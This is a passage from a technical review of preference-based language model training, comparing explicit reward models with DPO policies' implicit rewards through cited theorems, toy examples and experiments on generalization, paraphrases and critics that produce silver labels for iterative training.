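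Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Swamy and colleagues had each classifier pick the best of up to 25 summaries, generated by either the model trained on examples or the offline DPO policy. For large N, the reward model's picks had the highest win rate, followed by those of the policy without a reference model and then the DPO policy's. This ranking was the same at both model sizes and for both sources of summaries.

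So the reward model did rank better, and the scale of the scores can't be the reason. The learning rate could still explain at least part of the difference. The reward model was trained at ten times the learning rate of the DPO policy, and the team chose the policy's low rate because it gave better DPO results. The HH-RLHF experiment in *Ultra-DPO* showed that settings that make a policy write well don't necessarily make it classify well.

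### Other explanations for the better policies

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels for these samples come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so the samples contain no new information about preferences. This is the data-processing argument again, and it has the same weakness because it leaves out how well a real policy learns from each kind of example.

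One experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* fits Tang's view rather well, though it was designed to test a different idea, that reward models make better use of varied data. The human-labelled pairs came from many models, so the experiment used pairs sampled from a single model instead, the one trained on example summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on this narrower dataset reached a win rate of 56.8% at 1.4 billion parameters. Online DPO from the same starting point reached 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline policy reached 65.2%.

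Swamy and colleagues argue that varied data can't be what makes the reward model useful, because the reward model still added 8.4 points to the offline policy. But when the offline pairs were themselves on-policy, online training's lead from the same starting model fell from 6.4 points to 2, and the benefit returned when the samples came from a newer policy. This is what one would expect if fresh samples matter. The comparison is loose, however, because GPT-4o replaced the human labellers and also judged the results.

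Another possible explanation for the gap is that offline training fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. The penalty in the RLHF objective is an average over the policy's own samples, and offline DPO doesn't use those samples. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DPO can have more solutions than RLHF because its derivation drops a constraint. In a small example with three responses, the RLHF solution puts all its probability on the first, while a range of policies minimizes the DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Both arms of their experiment used the same form of regularization, and earlier work had found that adding an explicit penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap.

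Extra examples might also make a good policy easier to find, even if they add no new information. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts used for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. This is evidence against the idea that the gain comes simply from having more silver labels.

They didn't reject the remaining explanation, Lin and colleagues' finding that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar data, and their own best-of-N results are consistent with it. But their reward models also did better on held-out pairs from the training dataset, so something else must give reward models an advantage on familiar data.

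### A simple judge narrows the search

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues prefer requires that the reward function be simpler than the best policy for it, and that training need fewer examples to find a simple function than a complicated one. Neural networks seem to meet the second condition, even when they are large enough to represent very complicated functions.

If both conditions hold, the first stage of training finds a fairly simple reward function that fits the labels, and the second stage finds the best policy for that function. Together, the two stages choose only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This set is smaller than the set of all policies, which direct training chooses from, so narrowing it down takes fewer labels.

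Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this. If the reinforcement learning stage is exact, two-stage training gives the same result as directly fitting a policy to the labels when that policy must be optimal for some simple reward. They know of no convenient way to impose that restriction without a reward model. This doesn't contradict their first theorem, which assumed that both methods search the full set of functions.

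But if every reward function corresponds to one best policy, why should the policy be harder to learn? A policy writes one token at a time, so it must account for every way the response could continue. In the setting without a reference model, the probability of the next token is proportional to exp(Q), where

Q(x, y₁…y_t) = log Σ exp( r(x, y′) )

and the sum runs over every complete response y′ that begins with the tokens y₁…y_t. A reward model has to learn only r, the value of a finished response. A policy has to learn Q, which compresses the value of an enormous number of unfinished ones. Getting Q from the policy takes a logarithm, while getting it from r takes the whole sum. The two contain the same information, but one is much harder to compute from the other than the reverse.

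This argument applies to DPO too. Its loss looks like a classifier's, but DPO adjusts next-token probabilities, so it has to learn the more complicated function.

Swamy and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling on summarization with reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest picked summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as the largest did, and a large reward model did not help a small policy. Using a larger policy did raise the win rate. They take this as evidence that the function needed to judge summaries well is simpler than the one needed to write them well. But the three reward models could also have performed alike because each had learned all it could from 93,000 noisy human choices, regardless of the task's complexity.

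### Two tasks without a gap

If the theory is right, a reward model should stop helping on tasks where judging a response is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks to test this.

In the first experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the policy summarized a post in two words. A response that short requires almost no planning, so learning to write one should be about as easy as learning to judge one. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and their labels, and it judged the results on 6,000 prompts. The offline DPO policy had a win rate of 21.9%, and a round of online DPO raised it to 23.2%, a gain of about 1 point. The gain for full-length summaries from the same size of model was 9.6 points.

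The second task needed a more complicated judge. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary that the model is never given. A perfect judge would need the reference summary for every post, and a model that had it could write it out. Online DPO didn't improve on the offline policy, scoring 0.352 against 0.354. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so the offline policy could still be improved.

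Both results match the prediction, and none of the rival explanations that Swamy and colleagues considered gave a reason in advance to expect them on these tasks. But each task changed more than how hard it is to judge a response relative to producing one. Twenty-five samples of a two-word summary are likely to contain many duplicates, particularly at the low sampling temperature of 0.1, which keeps a model close to its most probable output, so the best and worst of them would make a less informative pair. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model that can't see the references may just be a poor critic, which shouldn't improve a policy under any theory. Reporting the reward model's accuracy on each task would have helped to separate these possibilities.

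ROUGE-L also rewards exact wording. Razin and colleagues argue that policies make poor classifiers because they depend too much on exact wording. If so, policies should be at little disadvantage on this task, so the result fits that explanation too.

### How many labels a simple reward can save

The sparse task that Shi and colleagues constructed shows where such a saving could come from. The policy writes two tokens, y and then w, and the true reward is

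r(y, w) = β × ( s · ψ(y) + ψ₁(y, w) )

Here ψ(y) is a list of d features of the first token, and s is a list of weights, only k of which are nonzero. The last term is a single feature of both tokens together. Both learners are given how the second token contributes, so they only have to learn about the first.

For a reward model, the weights to learn are s, and a learner can exploit their sparsity. A policy chooses the first token before the second exists, so its score for y must also include what the second token is likely to add:

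s · ψ(y) + log E[ exp( ψ₁(y, w) ) ]

E is the average over second tokens drawn from the reference model. In the case Shi and colleagues construct, the policy needs nonzero weights on most of the d features to represent this extra term, so its target is no longer sparse. This is a small version of the argument about Q, that planning ahead turns a simple reward into a complicated policy. The argument holds here even though the reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters and both can represent the right answer.

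The policy's error is still at least of order d/n, but the reward model's error depends on how its weights are estimated. The earlier figure of k log d / n requires a slow method that allows only k non-zero weights. A faster method, which penalizes the total size of the weights, has error at most about √(k log d / n). The table takes d = 1,000 and k = 5 and ignores constants and smaller factors.

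| Labelled pairs | Policy, at least | Reward model, fast method, at most | Reward model, costly method, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.0035 |
| 29,000 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.0012 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.00035 |

With the fast method, the upper limit on the reward model's error is smaller than the lower limit on the policy's error only below roughly 29,000 pairs. Beyond that point, the theorem doesn't show an advantage for either one. With the slow method, the reward model's upper limit is about 29 times smaller than the policy's lower limit at every n, but the method tries every combination of features, so finding 5 relevant ones out of 1,000 would take about 8 trillion fits.

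Ordinary reward model training uses neither method, so the theorem supports Swamy and colleagues only to the extent that such training itself favors simple functions. The GPT-2 experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which reward models gained an advantage as labels became scarcer, is consistent with this but didn't measure how simple the learned rewards were.

### When the reward model is too weak

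The same work identifies conditions under which training a reward model first does harm. Shi and colleagues assume unlimited labels and exact training, and consider only what each network can represent. They measure a policy by its true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Which method gives the better policy? |
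|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They are equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both can represent the same functions | They are equal |
| No | No, and one can represent more than the other | It depends on the task |

In the third row, a weak reward model distorts the labels before the policy learns from them, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the wrong reward. DPO skips this step and can recover the best policy exactly. Shi and colleagues tested the second and third rows with GPT-2-large. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Both results agreed with the theory.

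In the fourth row, online DPO can beat both methods, but it receives additional true preference (gold) labels on its new samples, unlike the version that Swamy and colleagues tested. Its success therefore doesn't show that online DPO with silver labels would also beat both methods.

It is hard to say which row applies in practice. Reward models have sometimes been much smaller than the policies they train. For example, Shi and colleagues mention a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. They nevertheless think a weak policy class is the more common problem, because the policy's target is more complicated. The finding that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model could judge a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries suggests that a small judge needn't be weak, at least for summarization. A judge of long proofs or large programs might need much more capacity.

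### A policy can check what it can't write

Razin and colleagues challenge the theory on classification accuracy. They dispute the intuition that, because a DPO policy must learn both to rank good responses higher and to write them, its ranking must suffer if writing is harder. Swamy and colleagues rely on a similar intuition to explain why their reward models do better on held-out pairs.

Consider tasks where every response is either correct or incorrect. Razin and colleagues call a scoring function a *verifier with margin δ* if it scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Such a function ranks every pair of a correct and an incorrect response perfectly. They prove that a policy's implicit reward can be a verifier with margin δ even if, for every prompt,

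π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) × exp( δ / β )

where π(correct | x) is the total probability the policy gives to correct responses.

Suppose the reference model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, and take δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The factor exp(δ/β) is then exp(5), or about 148, so a policy can rank perfectly while writing a correct response no more than about once in 6.7 million attempts. This is possible because the implicit reward measures the relative change in probability since the start of training, and a tiny probability can grow by a large factor and still be tiny. So if the reference model can't find correct responses in a reasonable number of attempts, a policy that ranks perfectly may not be able to either.

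They then tested whether training produces such policies. A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. Each prompt described a network containing at least one such cycle. The preferred response was a valid route, and the rejected response listed the same points in an invalid order.

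Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on these pairs as a reward model and as a policy. Both ranked all the training pairs correctly. On new pairs, the policy's accuracy was 0.993 and the reward model's was 0.980, averaged over three runs. But the policy wrote no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

The theorem and the experiment are strong evidence against the claim that a policy must learn to write before it can rank, but weaker evidence against the claim about labels. The theorem shows that a policy able to rank but not write can exist, not how many labels training needs to find one. In the experiment, both classifiers were close to perfect when tested, so any difference in how fast they had learned no longer showed. Varying the number of training pairs would have tested the claim about labels more directly.

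The task may also suit policies unusually well. An invalid route contains at least one step between unconnected points. A policy could rank nearly all the pairs correctly without planning, just by lowering the probability of such steps. Writing a valid route requires planning, because permitted steps can lead to a dead end. The fault in a weak summary or an unhelpful answer often can't be traced to one token, and a policy might need more labels to detect it.

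Razin and colleagues deny only that a generation-verification gap explains the difference in classification accuracy. They allow that it may underlie the differences between language models trained with DPO and with RLHF. The two-word and ROUGE-L experiments measured the quality of the policies' output, so they don't conflict with the Hamiltonian-cycle result.

The reward model's advantage isn't uniform, even for the final policy. In the HH-RLHF experiment in *Ultra-DPO*, reinforcement learning with a reward model avoided the late decline seen with DPO, and its learned reward and win rate rose together over the whole range tested. But while the policies were close to the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate at the same distance from it. If the benefit came only from searching a smaller set of policies, there would be no obvious reason for DPO to lead early. The early lead could also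 come from the two methods' different training algorithms.

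## Is the advantage there because a policy's reward depends on exact wording?

A policy's dependence on exact wording explains some of its ranking errors well, particularly on responses that reword familiar content. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because reward models also lose accuracy on reworded responses, and policies sometimes rank mathematics and code better than reward models do. This explanation comes from Razin and colleagues, who asked how training on one preference pair changes the score of a response outside the training data.

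### How one training step changes each score

Each small training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on some pairs. To simplify the mathematics, Razin and colleagues assume that the hidden states stay fixed, so a step changes only the last layer. In a reward model, this layer is the list of weights u. In a policy, it is an output matrix U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The policy multiplies each token's row by the current hidden state to get a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

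For a reward model, one step on the pair (y_w, y_l) changes the score of another response y′ to a prompt x′ by

Δr(x′, y′) = ηg × h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) )

Here η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The score of y′ rises if its hidden state lines up better with the preferred response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. The words in y′ affect its score only through the hidden state. Since language models tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, what the reward model learns about one wording can carry over to another.

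For a policy, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, with token i from the new response and token j from the training response:

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ ηgβ² × [ Σ ρ(i, j) h_i · h_j over the tokens of y_w − Σ ρ(i, j) h_i · h_j over the tokens of y_l ]

The hidden states h_i and h_j are the ones just before each token, from which the policy predicts it. The new ingredient is the coefficient ρ, which depends on the tokens themselves:

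ρ(i, j) = [1 if i and j are the same token, otherwise 0] − p_j(i) − p_i(j) + Σ p_i(v) p_j(v)

Here p_j(i) is the probability of token i in the position of token j, p_i(j) is the reverse, and the last sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two tokens are identical, ρ is positive and the policy behaves much like a reward model. If they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

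Suppose the policy can answer a question with one of four words, and gives "agree" a probability of 0.4, "certainly" 0.3, "disagree" 0.2 and "never" 0.1. The last term of ρ is then 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.3. When the update raises the score of "agree", the coefficient is −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4 for "certainly" and −0.1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.2 for "never". So this half of the update lowers the synonym's score twice as fast as the opposite's, only because the policy gave the synonym a higher probability.

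The other half of the update lowers the rejected word, "disagree". Its coefficients are −0.2 for "certainly" and 0 for "never", and the formula subtracts them. Both words end up with −0.2, so the update doesn't rank one above the other.

### Why two untrained words stay tied

That tie isn't a coincidence of the chosen numbers. When a response is a single token y, the policy's log-probability is

log π(y | x) = U_y · h_x − log Σ exp( U_v · h_x )

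where U_y is the row for token y and h_x is the hidden state after the prompt. The second term, the softmax normalizer, is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two of them. With U⁰ for the matrix before training, the difference in implicit reward between tokens a and b is

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β ( U_a − U_b ) · h_x − β ( U⁰_a − U⁰_b ) · h_x

A step on a preference pair therefore adds a multiple of h_x to the preferred token's row, subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's row, and leaves the other rows unchanged. If neither a nor b ever appeared as a response in training, their rows keep their initial values. The two halves of the equation are then equal, so the difference is exactly zero however long training lasts.

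A toy example shows the contrast. In the only training pair, "agree" is preferred to "disagree", and the test pair is "certainly" against "never". The reward model's hidden states have two dimensions, the first of which roughly tracks agreement, and its weights u start at (0, 0). Both classifiers start with a tie on the training pair, so g is 0.5. Both η and β are 1.

For the reward model, the step adds 0.5 × [(1, 0.2) − (−1, 0.2)] to u, so u becomes (1, 0). For the policy, let h_x be (1, 1). The step adds (0.5, 0.5) to the row for "agree" and subtracts it from the row for "disagree", which raises the logit for "agree" by 1 and lowers the logit for "disagree" by 1.

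| Word | Hidden state after the word | Reward model's score | Policy's probability, before and after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | (1, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.55 |
| disagree | (−1, 0.2) | −1.0 | 0.20 → 0.05 | −1.45 |
| certainly | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.30 → 0.19 | −0.45 |
| never | (−0.7, 0.6) | −0.7 | 0.10 → 0.06 | −0.45 |

The reward model now prefers "certainly" to "never" with a probability of 0.82, although it was trained on neither word. The policy has learned the training pair just as well but gives the two new words the same score. It has also made "certainly" less likely than before, because "agree" gained more probability than "disagree" lost.

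The difference arises because a reward model processes the whole response before scoring it, so its final hidden state can reflect what "certainly" means. A policy predicts the word from a hidden state computed from the prompt alone, so the word affects the score only through its own row of U. In longer responses, the policy's later hidden states also reflect the earlier words, so the difference is smaller.

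### What the theorem proves and assumes

Razin and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. It assumes fixed hidden states, training responses of one token each, and a training set that both classifiers can rank perfectly. Both train by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the policy's reference model is its own starting point. The theorem then compares them on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training:

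- Both classifiers eventually rank every training pair correctly.
- The policy's accuracy on the new pairs is exactly 50% at every point in training, since a tie counts as half.
- The reward model eventually ranks correctly at least every new pair that the *max-margin separator* ranks correctly. This is the smallest list of weights that puts each preferred training response at least 1 above the rejected one.

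The guarantee for the reward model holds only if the hidden states of "certainly" and "never" differ along the direction that separates the training responses. Otherwise, the reward model may rank the two words no better than chance. The negative result for the policy holds regardless of the hidden states. Razin and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier proof that policies can generalize to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

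Holding the hidden states fixed matters more for the policy than for the reward model, because it removes one way a policy could learn about synonyms. If training can also change h_x, a step on the pair above moves h_x towards U_agree − U_disagree. This makes "certainly" more likely relative to "never" if the starting model's output rows for "certainly" and "agree" are similar, as they may well be for synonyms. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the whole network adds terms to their formulas, and that these terms are hard to interpret because they depend on the architecture. They rely on experiments to show that the added terms don't cancel the effect.

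Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero during training, also breaks the exact tie. *To See the Unseen* (2026) proves that in an ordinary softmax classifier that already fits its data well, training with such a penalty moves the output rows of unseen tokens closer together. The result doesn't cover DPO, but the one-token case is easy to work out. The preference loss doesn't change the rows of unseen tokens, so weight decay only shrinks them, and the score of the word that the starting model favoured falls more. In the toy example, the policy would then rank "never" above "certainly" for a reason unrelated to the labels.

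### A test with paraphrased answers

Razin and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether the effect persists in ordinary training, with longer responses and every weight trainable. The prompts, from the Persona dataset, ask language models whether they agree with various statements. The researchers used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, and wrote the responses by hand.

| | Expresses agreement (preferred) | Expresses disagreement (rejected) |
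|---|---|---|
| Training wording | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is", followed by "yes" or "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:", followed by "no" or "never" |
| Paraphrase, used only for testing | "My response would be", followed by "certainly" or "absolutely" | "I lean toward", followed by "not really" or "nope" |

They trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters both as reward models and as policies, with three runs each. Both kinds of classifier ranked the original wordings perfectly, even on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the reward models stayed perfect, while the policies' accuracy was 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

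An accuracy of 2% is stranger than a failure to generalize, because the one-token theorem predicts 50% and reversing every choice these policies made would give 98%. The general formula allows accuracy below 50%, since ρ can be negative for words that could replace one another.

The wordings suggest a more specific cause. The preferred paraphrase begins with "My", as does one of the rejected training responses, while no training response begins with "I". Training against that rejected response would tend to lower the probability of "My" as an opening word, which could be enough to make the policy score the preferred paraphrase lower. The policy would still be relying on tokens over meaning, but the near-zero score would be partly due to these particular sentences, and different paraphrases might have given a score closer to chance.

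The experiment also has only two preferred and two rejected paraphrases, which make four pairs. Because the same four pairs recur, more prompts add little variety, and an all-or-nothing result is less surprising than it looks. The experiment shows that a policy can fail completely where a reward model succeeds, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens on real preferences.

The reward models' perfect score fits the theory closely. Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin separator from the hidden states of the original language models, before any preference training. This separator ranked 100% of the paraphrases correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others, so the hidden states already contained the information needed to generalize.

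### How well the account fits real preference data

On UltraFeedback, policies trained on 2,000 pairs ranked paraphrased responses about 11 points less accurately than reward models did. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the paraphrases, telling it to keep the meaning and reuse as few words as possible. They read 40 of them and found that 39 preserved the meaning. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and marked 9 as potentially invalid.

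The policies were already about 11 points behind the reward models on the original test responses. Rewording the responses lowered the reward models' scores by 6.5 points and the policies' by 6.7. Reward models fell by 10.7 points when the responses were translated into French and 9.0 in Spanish, while policies fell by only 3.0 and 3.4. If the policies did worse because they depend more on exact wording, we would expect them to lose more than the reward models, especially after translation, which leaves few of the original words.

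Razin and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the ordinary test set already tests rewording, because its responses also differ in wording from the training responses. If so, the policies' low accuracy on that set already reflects most of the damage from rewording. That is plausible, and it would also explain why Lin and colleagues found little or no gap on familiar data after training on far more pairs, since a larger dataset leaves fewer wordings unseen. But it makes the account harder to test, because a gap on either kind of data counts as support. It also leaves unexplained why policies were more accurate on the French responses than on English paraphrases, though this may be because a translation keeps names, numbers and formatting that a paraphrase may change.

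The results after training on mathematics are much better evidence, because reward models and policies were equally accurate on familiar pairs, and only the policies fell to near chance on mathematics pairs from another benchmark. Razin and colleagues treat the change of benchmark as a change in wording, but the two sets of problems may differ in other ways too.

Reward models aren't immune to wording either. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark that alters the inputs of reward models, proposes a remedy for them. Its training objective has two parts: the reward model should match the target score s, and it should give a response y and an automatic paraphrase ỹ similar scores:

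( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

A larger α made the reward models more robust, and training on paraphrases also made them more robust to other kinds of alteration. The same penalty could be added to an implicit reward, where the need may be greater. However, the benchmark's experiments used explicit reward models.

### Ruling out other differences between the two classifiers

Besides their dependence on tokens, the two scores differ in two ways that could each cause the gap. A policy's score adds up predictions made at every position, and the hidden states partway through a response may be misleading because they don't yet reflect its full meaning. The policy's score also subtracts the log-probability under the reference model, which a reward model's score doesn't do.

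Razin and colleagues tested two possible causes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the UltraFeedback data. They built a reward model that scores the average of the hidden states across the response instead of the last one, and a policy classifier that uses the log-probability alone. Each variant behaved like the standard version of its type, so neither difference seems to be the main cause. They tested only one language model, however, and they note that intermediate states could still do harm when the last word reverses a response's meaning. A third possible cause, that policies struggle because writing is harder than judging, fits poorly with their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, in which a policy ranked routes almost perfectly but couldn't write any.

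Another check comes from a generative judge that scores a response by the probability of "Yes". In the equivalent formula for this judge, the coefficient that links a new response to a preferred training response is never negative. The judge ranked the Persona paraphrases perfectly. After training on mathematics, it scored 91.8% on the other benchmark's mathematics pairs, about 40 points above the policy. Both results fit the view that the output layer itself isn't the problem.

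*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) attributes wrong rankings instead to a policy network that can't represent the true reward. In its example, a single parameter controls the rewards of three responses. Raising the reward of the first lowers that of the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. If most labels compare the first and third responses, fitting those labels can misrank the second and reduce the policy's expected reward. Such a policy could fail on wordings it had trained on, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. This limitation probably doesn't explain the gap in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, because their policies fitted nearly all their training pairs, but it could matter for smaller networks or more varied data.

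### Wider gaps between scores

Reward models also have a wider *reward margin*, the gap between the two scores in a pair, than policies. Razin and colleagues trained both on UltraFeedback and measured the average margin in standard deviations of each classifier's scores. On familiar data it was 1.01 for reward models and 0.81 for policies, and on reworded or translated responses it was 0.98 and 0.76.

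There is reason to expect this if a policy's reward depends on exact wording. In the one-token case, the policy's margin on unseen words is exactly zero, and a weaker form of this effect would narrow its margins on partly new wording. But the chat-trained reward models had their widest margin, 1.09, on the public benchmark's mathematics pairs, where their accuracy was near chance.

These measurements come from fixed test pairs, not from responses the policy sampled in training, so they are only indirect evidence that reward models would speed up reinforcement learning. Scoring by hidden states also doesn't guarantee wide margins. After training on mathematics, the generative judge had an average margin of 0.25 on chat and code, less than half the policy's 0.60.

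### Where the policy does better

Under the theory, reward models should have no particular advantage when the subject changes. A reward model generalizes between responses with similar hidden states, and the hidden states of a chat response and a computer program may have little in common. Razin and colleagues correctly predicted that the reward models' lead would disappear in this case.

Razin and colleagues didn't predict that policies would be more accurate than reward models. On the benchmark's code pairs, policies trained on chat were more accurate in 72% of runs, reward models were more accurate in none, and the rest were ties. Policies trained on mathematics were more accurate on code in 89% of runs. They say that other factors must be involved and leave them to future research.

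A dependence on tokens could be one of those factors. If the correct answers in a benchmark share some habit of style or notation that the wrong ones lack, a classifier that relies on surface features may score higher without judging correctness any better. Rewriting both responses in each pair in a common style would test this. In any case, the larger experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that the policies' lead depends on the training data, since the reward model usually did better there on the same benchmark's reasoning pairs.

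### Can a different training signal fix the implicit reward?

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that implicit rewards can rely on superficial cues, but they argue that the problem is how the log-ratio is trained, not the log-ratio itself. An ordinary loss constrains only the total log-ratio for a complete response, not how that total is divided among tokens. A ten-token response with a total of 5 could have 0.5 on every token, or all 5 on an opening phrase that happens to be common in correct answers.

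Their remedy applies the label to every *prefix*, meaning the response up to a given token. The score of a prefix of t tokens is its average log-ratio:

v(t) = (β / t) × Σ log( π(y_i | x, y_1…y_{i−1}) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_1…y_{i−1}) ), summed over i = 1 to t

Training pushes the score of every prefix above a set margin if the final answer is correct, and below the negative of that margin if the answer is wrong. This trains the score to estimate whether a solution that begins this way tends to succeed, without assuming that each step was right or needing labels for individual steps.

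Gao and colleagues trained the classifiers on solutions written in a structured format, then used ProcessBench to test how well they found errors in mathematical reasoning written in a different format. ProcessBench results are F1 scores, where higher is better. The explicit reward model in the comparison is Q-RM.

| Language model | Implicit reward, DPO | Implicit reward, every prefix | Explicit reward model |
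|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

With the new training signal, the implicit reward matched or beat the explicit reward model for all four language models. The improvement was much smaller in best-of-N selection among solutions in the familiar format, at 1.8 points for the smallest Qwen model and 0.1 for the largest. One would expect this pattern if the old training signal let the implicit reward rely on formatting.

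The result weakens the case that a policy's log-probabilities must generalize badly, but it doesn't refute the analysis by Razin and colleagues. Standard DPO never trained its score to find faulty steps, so part of the gain may come from matching the training to the test. The labels came from automatic checks of mathematical answers, which are far less ambiguous than human preferences. The experiment also changed the format of the reasoning without testing paraphrases directly. Running the prefix method on the Persona responses or the UltraFeedback paraphrases would show whether it also reduces the dependence on exact wording.

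Even a policy that ranks paraphrases correctly may become less likely to write them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracked policies during DPO on a fixed dataset and found that probability concentrated on the single response that was already most likely. Nearly every other response became less likely as training continued, including the preferred responses and responses the policy had never trained on. In the toy example, "certainly" lost more than a third of its probability in one step, although it means the same as the preferred answer.

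## How does a critic label a model's own samples without new human queries?

A critic trained on a fixed set of gold labels can score any response, including ones that nobody has judged. Developers use the critic to keep training a policy after the gold labels run out. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the critic ranks them, and the ranking supplies new preference pairs for DPO. Producing these silver labels takes only computing time. However, a critic tends to repeat the same mistakes, so adding more of its labels stops helping at some point.

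### The procedure with a static critic

A static critic stays fixed while the policy changes. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a reward model on the gold labels.
2. Sample several responses from the policy for each prompt in a batch.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Pair a high-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one, and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.
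5. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

Human labels are needed only to train the critic, which can then label the policy's own samples. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and the critic scores them 1.9, 0.7, 0.4 and −1.1. The best and worst responses form a pair, with the best labeled as preferred. Their scores differ by 3, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 95% chance that the label is right. DPO then trains on the pair as if the label were certain.

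An early version comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, who went through the first five steps once, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries by other language models. A policy with 770 million parameters then wrote eight summaries of each post, and the ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament. Eight summaries need seven comparisons, each of which yields a training pair. In place of the DPO loss, they used

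L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The first term raises the log-probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one until the gap reaches δ. The second term keeps the policy close to an example summary, y_ref. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of an older 6-billion-parameter RLHF model by 66% to 34%.

In this version, all the samples come from the policy as it was before preference training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the pairs should instead come from the policy that training is trying to reach. They approximate it with the samples they have. The initial policy writes 64 responses, and the procedure keeps 8, accepting a response with reward r with probability

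exp( (r − r_max) / β )

where r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. With β at 0.5, a response one point below the maximum has a 14% chance of acceptance. This filter imitates sampling from the best policy for that reward function, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β). A β near zero keeps only the top scorers and so trusts the critic completely, while a very large β ignores the critic. Of the four values that Liu and colleagues tried, from 0 to 5, 0.5 worked best.

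*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a full recipe for training in repeated rounds. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on example answers, then ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the policy generated 8 or 16 responses per prompt (the paper gives both figures), half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 for variety. The reward model then picked the best and worst responses to each prompt.

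AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to compare a policy's answers with those of a reference model, and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. The win rate on this test was 10.2% after fine-tuning on examples, 22.5% after ordinary offline DPO and 31.3% after the three rounds. Fresh samples may not explain all of the gain over offline DPO, because the critic started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. The policy may therefore have learned indirectly from some of Meta's labels.

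### Which responses should form a pair?

Taking the best and worst responses makes the label more reliable. To estimate how much, suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution and the critic's score adds an independent error with the same spread.

| Pair | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|
| Two responses chosen at random | 75% |
| Best and second best of 8 | 65% |
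| Best of 8 and a random other one | 83% |
| Best and worst of 8 | 96% |
| Best and worst of 16 | 99% |

The same critic is right 75% or 96% of the time, depending on which responses it compares. Doubling the number of samples from 8 to 16 adds little.

Selection also amplifies any bias in the critic. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.19 between score and length for an older reward model, UltraRM-13B. With a correlation of that size, the preferred response in a random pair is about 0.2 standard deviations longer than the rejected one. When the pair consists of the best and worst of eight samples, the difference is more than 0.5 standard deviations.

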